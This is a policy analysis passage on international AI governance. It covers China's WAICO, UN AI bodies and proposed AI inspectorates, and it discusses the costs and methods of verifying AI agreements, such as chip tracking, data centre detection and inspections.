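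According to E-International Relations, informal bodies may be especially useful when national leaders distrust each other. Leaders can quietly allow limited technical cooperation, or lower-level officials can continue it on their own. This could apply to the United States and China, since China was not a founding member of the network and testing specialists on both sides would benefit from comparing methods. But this depends on few people watching. Frontier AI now gets attention from presidents, and a leader who wants to stop such contacts can easily find out about them.

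At the UN, governments mostly used an institution they already had. In September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The General Assembly settled the terms of both bodies eleven months later, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy, held its first session in July 2026.

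Neither body can make binding rules. The lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras notes in a commentary on AI institutions that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that UN members are not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Because of that limit, the UN could go ahead without every member's support. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. An inspectorate could not have worked over American opposition, because most of the leading developers are American. A panel that reads published research can work without American approval, although it will learn less about unreleased models.

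The UN's advisory body on AI considered an international AI agency in 2024 and decided not to recommend one yet. It thought governments might need a body with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious. Jupille and colleagues would predict this sequence of small additions to an existing organisation now and a new organisation after things go wrong.

### How China founded an organisation in a year

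The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) doesn't fit either theory neatly. It is a new organisation with its own treaty, which should make it hard to create, but China organised it without a crisis to prompt it.

China proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Premier Li Qiang made the proposal in a speech at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that for almost a year no other country publicly announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with António Guterres in attendance. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the next day he described WAICO as a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi Jinping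 had proposed in 2023.

Eight more states joined soon after. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 members at that point: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. None belongs to the G7 or the EU, and China is the only one with leading frontier developers. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

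The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI. Its stated purposes include dealing jointly with AI's risks, and China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions safety among its aims, but its work is mainly about access to the technology. SESEC lists its three priorities as helping developing countries build their AI skills, matching countries that need AI products and services with those that can supply them, and supporting the UN's work. WAICO will also try to align its members' technical standards and governance rules. It has no inspectors, and its members accept no limits on what their companies may train.

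WAICO has only two organs. The Council, made up of the member states, makes decisions and elects a chairperson with regard to fair geographical distribution. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and admit observers, so WAICO could grow without a new treaty. Any state may apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and a member can leave with at least a year's notice.

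Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council can also take account of a member's development and capacity to pay. By borrowing a scale that governments already use, the founders avoided an argument that can be long at a new organisation. The scale may still leave one country paying a large share. If, to use invented figures, China paid 50 units and the other 37 members averaged two units each, China would cover 40 per cent of the dues.

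WAICO can also get money from companies, individuals, other governments and paid projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they must not distort WAICO's purposes. These rules will matter if WAICO ever sets standards for the companies that fund it.

### Who can carry a vote

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. With 29 members, a quorum is 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so any 14 members could carry a decision. Magliveras calculates 13, which is one too few.

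| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The table assumes that everyone who attends also votes. Magliveras worries that, with only three members, a single vote could decide matters. At a quorum of two, both members would have to vote in favour unless one abstained, because abstentions do not usually count as votes. His broader concern is fair, since an organisation with three members would be little more than a private arrangement among them. With 38 members, 18 of them, fewer than half, could outvote the others present at a thinly attended meeting. China has no formal veto, so its influence will depend on its money, its technology and its position as host.

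### Where the organisation stands

WAICO needs three ratifications to come into force. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify it and referred to the organisation as still being set up, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On 18 November, the Russian state news service Vesti reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a resolution accepting the agreement and that Russia's foreign ministry would notify China, which keeps the official record of ratifications.

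The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that Russia's resolution and the agreement as a whole both took effect on 26 November. The second claim is doubtful because only two states, China and Russia, have ratified the agreement. A third could ratify at any time, and the other 35 would still be free to wait. Signing took one day, but many of those states will have to put the agreement through their own approval procedures.

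### Whether shallow duties explain the speed

The simplest explanation is that WAICO's members promised very little. A government that joins owes dues and some cooperation, and can hope for training, technology and a say in new standards in return. It does not have to open its laboratories to inspectors or pass a law restricting its companies. Members have little reason to cheat, so the founders did not need to negotiate inspections or penalties, which take up much of the time in arms control talks.

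Light duties alone do not make an agreement quick to reach. The Council of Europe's AI convention also imposes fairly light duties on its parties, but it took three years of preparation and 21 months of drafting. Its negotiators had to reconcile more than fifty governments that disagreed about whether the rules should cover private companies. WAICO, by contrast, was a project "devised and so far executed by one state", as Magliveras describes it, and governments that disliked the plan could stay away.

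Two other treaty-based organisations help to separate these explanations.

| Organisation | Main sponsor | From first formal step to signature | From signature to entry into force | What members owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Renewable Energy Agency | Germany | 9 months, to January 2009 | 17 months | Dues |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | China | 21 months, to June 2015 | 6 months | Shares in $100 billion of capital |
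| WAICO | China | 12 months, to July 2026 | Two known ratifications after 4 months | Dues |

The renewable energy agency resembles WAICO in having a committed sponsor and a mandate to promote a technology. Shallow duties explain the bank less well, because its members committed substantial money. But China put up about 30 per cent of the capital, and the other members could expect loans, contracts or influence in return. In Keohane's terms, China expected to gain more than it spent, and it made joining worthwhile for the others.

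None of these organisations restricts what its members may do at home. Judging from this small sample, a determined sponsor can found a treaty-based body in a year or two if it offers members a benefit and doesn't ask them for restraint. A sponsor of an AI inspectorate would offer safety, which countries would enjoy whether or not they joined, and would ask for restraint from the countries that least want to accept it.

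In the cases Jupille and colleagues studied, governments agreed on a new institution fairly easily when they could not foresee who would gain or lose most from it, but later changes to it were unavoidable and contentious. WAICO's members have agreed to coordinate technical standards without knowing what the standards will be. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of standards led by China. When the standards are decided, members that buy both American and Chinese systems may face a disagreement that they did not need to have in 2026.

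China's position also explains why it created a new body when others used existing ones. Jupille and colleagues start from the institutions that already exist, but the institutions available differ by country. China, like most African states, belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, where much of the early work on AI principles took place. A government that cannot use or select such clubs has fewer easy options to try before it founds its own.

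### Five models for an AI agency

Most people who call for an international AI agency have something stronger in mind than WAICO. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues describe four possible bodies, each based on existing organisations. The table splits their governance body in two because setting standards and inspecting laboratories place very different demands on a government.

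| Model | Precedent | What the body would do | What governments would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific commission | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Assess the evidence on capabilities and risks | Almost nothing |
| Standards body | International Civil Aviation Organization | Set safety standards and audit national regulators | Outsiders judging their regulators |
| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency | Check laboratories and data centres | Outsiders inside sensitive sites |
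| Access body | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Bring useful AI to poorer countries | Money, and some sharing of technology |
| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Do safety research with pooled staff and computing power | Money, and sharing of leading researchers |

The existing bodies are of the cheaper kinds. The UN panel is a scientific commission, WAICO mostly works to widen access to AI, and the safety institutes do some of the technical work that a standards body would need. No government has founded an inspectorate for AI.

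In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a version of the standards body that would not inspect companies directly. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators met its standards, and certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones. Companies would still answer to their own governments, so countries would give up less sovereignty than they would to an inspectorate. The import ban would enforce the standards only if the certified countries were a large enough market for others to care about losing access.

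A joint safety laboratory needs access to the strongest models, so its staff may learn things that help a country or company build stronger ones. Governments could limit the laboratory to narrow safety topics, but then its best researchers might prefer to work for a company with better models.

In September 2026 more than twenty leaders called for an AI agency backed by the United Nations. UN backing can take several forms, which give an agency very different powers.

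| Route | Who has to agree | Earlier example | Power over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | A majority, or two-thirds on important questions | UN Environment Programme, 1972 | None without their consent |
| Separate treaty, with an agreement linking the body to the UN | Every state that wants to join | World Health Organization, 1948 | Binds only members |
| Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 | Can bind every UN member |

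The General Assembly could found an AI agency quickly, and it has already set up the panel and the dialogue this way. Such an agency could publish guidance, train regulators and run a secretariat, but it could not enter an American or Chinese laboratory uninvited. The Security Council could in theory give it that right, but the United States and China both have a veto there, and the Iraqi precedent concerned a country that had just lost a war. UN backing would make an agency more legitimate and save some of the work of founding it, but it would not persuade either government to accept inspection.

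### Hidden costs of a cheap body

A body can be cheap to found and still be expensive for the system as a whole, partly because it can duplicate the work of others. Governments can now discuss AI in the UN dialogue, the OECD, the G7, the institute network, the Council of Europe, WAICO and the series of AI summits. If a country takes part in six such bodies, each meets three times a year, and an official needs two weeks to prepare for and attend each meeting, the country needs 36 weeks a year from someone who understands AI. The United States has enough staff for this, but Togo, which joined WAICO shortly after the signing, may have to miss some meetings.

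Membership of several bodies is sometimes useful. Kenya belongs to both the institute network and WAICO. Georgia joined WAICO and, according to the Treaty Database, signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024. Such countries could pass test methods from one group to the other and get help from both. They could also practise forum shopping, taking a question to whichever body is likely to give the answer they prefer. For example, a government whose model did badly in one body's tests could ask another to test it.

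Competing bodies can also undo the benefits of coordination. If the institute network and WAICO adopted different methods, nobody could compare an American model with a Chinese one, even if all members followed their own body's rules.

New bodies can weaken old ones. E-International Relations acknowledges that when governments keep choosing informal bodies, the established ones become less central and may lose some authority. The effect depends on whether a new body adds to an old one or replaces it. The Australia Group, an informal club of governments worried about weapons proliferation, supports the treaties on chemical and biological weapons by bringing national experts together. The institute network could support an AI treaty in the same way, developing tests while the treaty contains the binding commitments. WAICO's founders say they want to support the UN, but it is too early to know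 whether they will bring their disagreements to the UN dialogue or settle them in Shanghai first.

Officials' own interests also affect the choice. An informal network gives regulators contacts abroad, a reputation and some protection from politicians at home. Abbott and Faude treat this as one reason such bodies spread, and mention the international network of securities regulators as an example. In *The Origins of Informality* (2020), Charles Roger attributes the growth of informal organisations largely to domestic politics in powerful states, where officials prefer arrangements that limit legislators' involvement. On his account, a government may have an informal body because it suited its negotiators, even if the problem required a treaty.

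The rise from 78 informal bodies to 380 doesn't necessarily show that they work well, because officials would also have created many of them if they worked only moderately and were pleasant to run. Legislators can reduce the risk of misjudging a proposed AI body by asking what it would be unable to do, since they will usually hear about its low cost first.

International bodies can survive after they stop being useful. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray judged about 52 per cent of the international economic organisations she examined to be alive and functioning, about 38 per cent to be "zombies" that still existed but made little progress towards their goals, and about 10 per cent to be dead. Low running costs can make such bodies harder to close, because no minister gains much by saving their country a few thousand dollars a year, while the staff and the host country lose something.

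Some international bodies may never have had much of a function. Radoslav Dimitrov's *Empty Institutions* (2019), on environmental politics, argues that governments sometimes design institutions to be ineffective, so that they can appear to act and relieve the pressure for real policy. Abbott and Faude also accept that states may set up easily created bodies to signal action without taking more demanding steps. It's hard for outsiders to tell whether an AI forum is a modest first step or a substitute for action. A sunset clause, which would close the body after, say, five years unless its members voted to keep it, would at least make governments revisit that question.

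### Founding a body and giving it authority

WAICO is a treaty-based organisation that was created quickly, and the Proliferation Security Initiative is an informal one that gave its members no new powers. Both took less effort to found because governments were not asked to submit to anything. Legal form is therefore a poor guide to how hard a body is to create. It is more useful to estimate the effort of founding a body separately from the effort of giving it authority.

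The costs of founding a new international body are modest. They cover the founding text, the building, the first staff and the launch, and one willing government can pay most of them. But if the body is to have the power to judge, inspect or bind its members, each member must give up some sovereignty, and a sponsor cannot do that for them.

Organisations founded without authority have often waited a long time to get it. In civil aviation and shipping, two models for an AI standards body, member states first agreed on common standards and left each state to apply them.

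| Organisation | Founding treaty signed | In force | Outside checks on members became compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization | 1944 | 1947 | 1999 |
| International Maritime Organization | 1948 | 1958 | 2016 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 1993 | 1997 | 1997 |

Compulsory audits began 52 years after aviation's founding treaty entered into force, and 58 years after shipping's did. The chemical weapons organisation had inspectors from the beginning, but its treaty took twelve years to negotiate. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI agency, gained much of its inspection authority after it was founded.

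For decades many governments saw no need for audits, so the long waits do not prove that audits could have come sooner if governments had tried. The early years were still useful, because when the audits came, aviation officials had detailed standards to audit against and a staff that governments knew. An AI body founded now with little authority could do similar groundwork by defining incidents, agreeing test methods and training people who might later become inspectors. The danger is that its founding members, including those that joined because it was weak, would have a say in whether it ever became stronger.

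Outside pressure helped bring about the aviation audits. In 1992 the United States began checking whether other countries' aviation authorities met international standards, and it restricted flights by airlines from countries whose authorities did not. Governments that had seen no need for an outside audit now had a commercial reason to pass one. The aviation organisation started a voluntary audit programme in the mid-1990s and made it compulsory in 1999. A large market for AI services could apply similar pressure by admitting only models from countries whose regulators had passed an outside review. That would give countries a commercial reason to join a stronger AI body, which its founders cannot do by writing a better charter.

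## What it costs to check compliance and punish breaches

AI inspectors would have less to examine than aviation auditors, who can read a country's rules, question its officials and look at its aircraft. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that computing in an AI data centre leaves no physical trace showing whether it was permitted. Members of an AI agreement would therefore have to disclose more to each other or build equipment that does not yet exist.

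### What there is to check

An agreement might cover chips, the data centres that hold them, large training runs, safety tests and incidents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation RAND, splits verification into confirming what a country has declared and ruling out large undeclared activities. Confirming a declaration mostly requires access to a site or a model, but ruling out a secret project requires a search, even if the country is open about its declared sites.

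| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | Access it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a country or company admits to | Ready | Low: paperwork |
| Chip and power records | Who bought chips, and where large sites are | Ready for large sites | Low to moderate: sales and electricity data |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | About a year away | Low |
| On-site visits | Whether the declared chips are there and working | Ready | High |
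| Evaluation by outsiders | What a model can do under test | Ready, but the tests are immature | Moderate to high: the model, sometimes its weights |
| Hardware that reports its use | How much computing a chip did, and perhaps what for | Years away | Low on site, but everyone must trust the hardware |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, unreported incidents | Ready | Moderate: staff must be free to talk |

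Checks can deter cheating without being infallible, and combining them raises the chance of detection. If three independent methods each have a one-in-four chance of exposing a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58 per cent. In the earlier examples, a repeated bargain with a large gain from cheating needed a 33 per cent chance of detection, so 58 per cent would be enough. It would be too low if one successful breach would settle the race for good, which needed 75 per cent. Real methods are also less independent, which lowers the combined chance, since a state that hides a site well from satellites will probably hide it from its own electricity company too.

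### Finding chips and data centres

New chips would be fairly easy to control, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Chips already sold would be harder to control. A public dataset traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred secret sites of 10,000 chips each.

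Satellites can find sites of that size. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Electricity records are also hard to interpret, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw a steady load day and night too. Detection therefore gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners try to hide them. They take the lower figure from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better.

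These sizes affect where a treaty sets its limit. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to train a model of a given size, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's peak.

| Training run (calculations) | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
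| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare draft agreements, two of which prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A violator would have to hide 100,000 chips for most of a year, which they consider difficult. Another draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors clusters of 16 or more H100s. Sixteen H100s fill only two ordinary AI servers, which cannot be found from the air. A strict limit is therefore more expensive to check than a loose one, and better algorithms will push governments towards stricter limits.

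A trusted server can check where a declared chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if the signal went through ordinary optical fibre. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the same earlier study but gives a total below $1 million over several years. Even the higher estimate is very small compared with a chip company's profits. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, and someone trying to cheat could interfere with the network or take over a server.

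Companies disagree in public about whether this would work. The proposed Chip Security Act would make exporters verify where their chips are. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's association called the act's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could comply, according to his account in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia then announced on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its own location tool for American audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the world's total.

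A low-tech alternative is to check a random sample of chips. An agency picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has a day or two to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. If a company has secretly resold 5 per cent of its chips and the agency asks for 50, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one is missing. Data centres already replace broken chips, so Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, although embassy staff would need secure storage and training to spot fakes.

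On-site visits are the most familiar check, but inspectors can be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and putting dummy servers with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers in their place. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can counter such tricks by switching machines on and checking their cryptographic identity. Inspecting by video link is cheaper, but AI can now fake a live feed. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that the inspector direct the camera and make unpredictable requests.

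### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can confirm that 50,000 chips are in the right building without knowing what anyone is training on them. One way to find out is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the copy's contents, but it would no longer match if the developer altered the copy. The inspectors then pick a few stretches of the run at random. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats each stretch from one saved copy to the next, and the result should match the later copy. Meters on the power supply can show whether the declared runs account for all the electricity used, so a second, secret run would stand out.

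Nobody has built a working system for verifying AI agreements between rival states. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect a determined state could get around the chip and sensor layers until engineers have made substantial progress.

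Ansari rated twenty hardware methods by how close they are to use and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chips that count their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so a government that ordered them today might wait five and a half to eight years. Ansari adds that the leverage to require them depends on a few companies making all the advanced chips, and that this may change in the meantime.

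*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often stand in for verification methods that are not yet ready. Negotiators can therefore choose between an early agreement that relies on intrusive inspections and a later one that relies on less intrusive technology. A government that refuses inspections and will not fund the technology has in practice decided against a limit on training.

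### Tests, incidents and research

Outsiders can already test a model's capabilities before release, but they need to know that the company later sells the same model, which a fingerprint of the weights would confirm. The tester's independence is harder to secure, since companies hire their own auditors under the White House Accord. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies pay a fee based on the size and complexity of the work, without choosing the evaluator. A public body would approve the budget, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for the board that oversees company auditors. A treaty could use the same rule, and governments would then need to spend little on testing.

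AI incidents leave less evidence than nuclear accidents. Swedish monitors detected fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 before the Soviet Union announced the accident, but if a laboratory lost control of a model on its own network, nothing would cross a border for other countries to detect. Inspectors would depend on company logs and on staff willing to speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties from their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would offer the same percentages for reports of chip smuggling, paid from the fines (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). Such rewards cost the public almost nothing. They work less well in countries that whistleblowers cannot safely leave, so some proposals add asylum for the informant's family.

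Limits on AI research would be the hardest to check. Work cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) found that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100 chips. Inspectors could not find every computer of that size, so they would have to watch the relevant researchers instead, who number perhaps in the tens of thousands. Scher lists 28 possible methods for monitoring them, including interviews, resident auditors, sting operations and polygraphs. Several of these would be unwelcome in a democracy, and Scher accepts that some may prove undesirable.

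### What older inspectorates cost

Three existing bodies give an idea of the price of checking. The figures are approximate and describe the mid-2020s.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Over €400 million, including about €150 million for checking compliance | About 2,500, of whom some 275 are inspectors | Inspects declared nuclear material, with wider access in the roughly 140 states that have agreed to it |
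| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | About €80 million | Nearly 500 | Inspects declared sites routinely, and any site at short notice if a member requests it |
| Support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | About $2 million for the whole convention, including meetings | 4 | None: it organises meetings and collects members' reports |

The IAEA spends roughly €115,000 a year on each of the about 1,300 facilities and other locations it checks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspecting them all at the IAEA's cost per site would take between €39 million and €153 million a year. The estimate probably missed some sites, and companies have built many more since, but only some of these buildings hold AI chips. Even several times that amount would be small for an industry in which 10,000 advanced chips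 cost $300 million, at a rough $30,000 each. National enforcement already costs more than these inspections would. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the 2027 financial year for the agency that polices American export controls, although chips are only part of its work.

The support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of judging a body by its budget. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of checks, which American drug companies opposed because they feared for their trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. The chemical weapons organisation has much stronger formal powers, but no member has ever used the right its negotiators fought hardest over, which is to request a short-notice inspection of another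 member.

The IAEA gained its inspection powers over forty years. Its 1957 statute let it check projects that it had supported or that states had asked it to check. Its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material, and the agency's board approved a model agreement for these checks soon afterwards. Inspectors still concentrated on what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places at short notice. States can decline the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

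An AI agency that developed as the IAEA did would check only declared data centres for its first decades, and it might need a scandal like the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme before it could check undeclared ones. That would be far too slow for frontier AI.

### The cost in secrets

The IAEA is also a poor guide because it mostly inspects countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate would have to inspect the countries that lead in AI. The closest precedent is New START, the American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which allowed each side eighteen on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

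Secrets are also easier to steal in AI inspections than in nuclear ones, because the weights of a leading model would fit on a few portable drives. Suppose that a company values its best model at $10 billion, and that regular inspections raise the yearly risk of losing it by one percentage point. The expected loss for that company alone is $100 million a year, about as much as the whole inspectorate might cost. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why companies and governments will argue about access far longer than about budgets.

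The problem is worst for military data centres. Exempting them from an agreement would give cheats an obvious place to train models, but including them would require generals to admit foreigners to buildings that also process intelligence. A compromise might cap the number of chips at exempt sites and let inspectors count chips at the door without seeing what they run. The exemption could then hide a small violation but not the largest training runs.

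Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that checking chips' locations remotely could show an adversary where sensitive computers are and give hackers a new target, and that smugglers could find ways round it. Foreign buyers also worry about back doors. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, and the company denied that there were any. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill does not require a mechanism that could disable a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that backs the bill, quotes the relevant clause. The clause answers the fear of a hidden off-switch but not Hoefer's objection that location data could help an adversary.

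Inspections can be designed to reveal less about a site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a site's owner cover sensitive equipment, put papers away and log off computers before inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit. For AI, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests limiting visits to checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. Sensors outside the chips could also send data to a locked computer that reports only whether the data match the declared run. Both sides would inspect the computer before it was installed, and neither could read its contents afterwards.

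The weak point of these designs is whether the equipment can be trusted. Researchers have repeatedly broken the secure areas that chipmakers build into ordinary processors, and a state that physically holds a device has plenty of time to study it. Ansari therefore suggests that the equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence for an inspector to find. A state could alter a few chips by hand, but not thousands. The larger danger is a flaw that somebody inserts at the factory, because it would be in every chip, and rivals would need to examine the design together before either could rely on it.

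### Whether AI could make monitoring cheaper

Much of an inspectorate's work is reading. Avellar and Grunewald think that language models could automate much of the review of export papers. Scher describes an AI reviewer that screens all the code in a laboratory and reports only suspected violations, so that no foreign inspector sees the rest. This could expose fewer secrets and reduce spending on salaries. But inspectors would need proof that the laboratory had submitted all of its code, and that nobody had tricked the reviewer into missing violations. The two sides would also have to agree on whose model to use.

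Neither work gives a figure for the saving, but a related result allows a rough estimate. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a month, 100 of them training runs, and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It flags 95 of the training runs and mistakenly flags 495 other jobs. Human inspectors examine 590 jobs instead of 10,000, which is 94 per cent fewer, and miss five training runs. This estimate assumes that nobody is trying to fool the software, and researchers have not systematically tested it against people who are.

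AI also makes some checks more expensive. Fake video is already a reason to send inspectors in person. If AI systems take over most research, inspectors will have to monitor programs that anyone can copy. Scher notes, however, that intensive monitoring of programs raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring of people. AI is likely to reduce the cost of checking declared activity much more than the cost of finding hidden sites, where there is too little evidence for a person or an AI to analyze.

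### Who pays for a punishment

Detecting breaches deters nobody unless consequences follow. Baker and colleagues note that a party that is cheating may refuse to cooperate with inspectors, and that an agreement can count the refusal itself as a breach. Without such a rule, a government could block every inspection and still insist that nobody had proved a breach.

| Penalty | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|
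| Suspending votes, aid or shared research | Scientists in the offending country; the agency may also lose information |
| Cutting off chips | Chipmakers and the countries that tax them |
| Closing markets to the offender's AI services | Businesses that already rely on those services |
| Financial sanctions | Banks and trading partners |
| Resuming the restricted activity | Everyone whom the agreement protected |

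Agencies suspend aid and voting rights because it is easy to do. The IAEA's board cut about twenty technical aid projects in Iran in 2007, and members of the chemical weapons organisation took away Syria's vote in 2021 after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. Neither measure changed much by itself. For harsher steps, the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

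Stronger penalties cost the countries that impose them. When the US government began requiring licences for sales of one model of Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. The target can also retaliate. That October, after the US extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earth exports. Both governments suspended their measures within weeks.

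Members who benefit from a sanction do not automatically share its cost. Suppose ten countries each gain 1 if a sanction brings an offender back into line, but one of them, the offender's only chip supplier, loses 3 by stopping sales. The group gains 7 overall, but the supplier ends up 2 worse off and will want to keep selling. If each of the other nine pays the supplier 0.3, every member ends up 0.7 better off. An agreement could include rules for such payments from the start. The UN Charter gives countries harmed by sanctions against others only a right to consult the Security Council about the problem.

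### Tying chip supply to membership

The most developed proposal for backing an AI agreement with strong penalties is to restrict chip sales. Belfield calls it a Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to non-nuclear states unless it goes under IAEA safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check whether each country's regulation met them. Countries that make advanced chips, or the machines to produce them, would sell large quantities only to countries that passed.

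Belfield would build the agreement in stages. Chipmakers would first give every advanced chip an identity number and report its sales to a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then check the registry at random, and new chips would carry security features. The last stage would be withholding chips from countries outside the agency. This threat could work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. It would also give countries a reason to join if they want data centres more than they fear oversight.

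Belfield expects objections from countries that resent a division between those allowed advanced chips and those denied them, and from China, which might see the agreement as another attempt to contain it. He thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agreement could raise standards in the Gulf or South-East Asia without affecting the main rivalry, between the United States and China.

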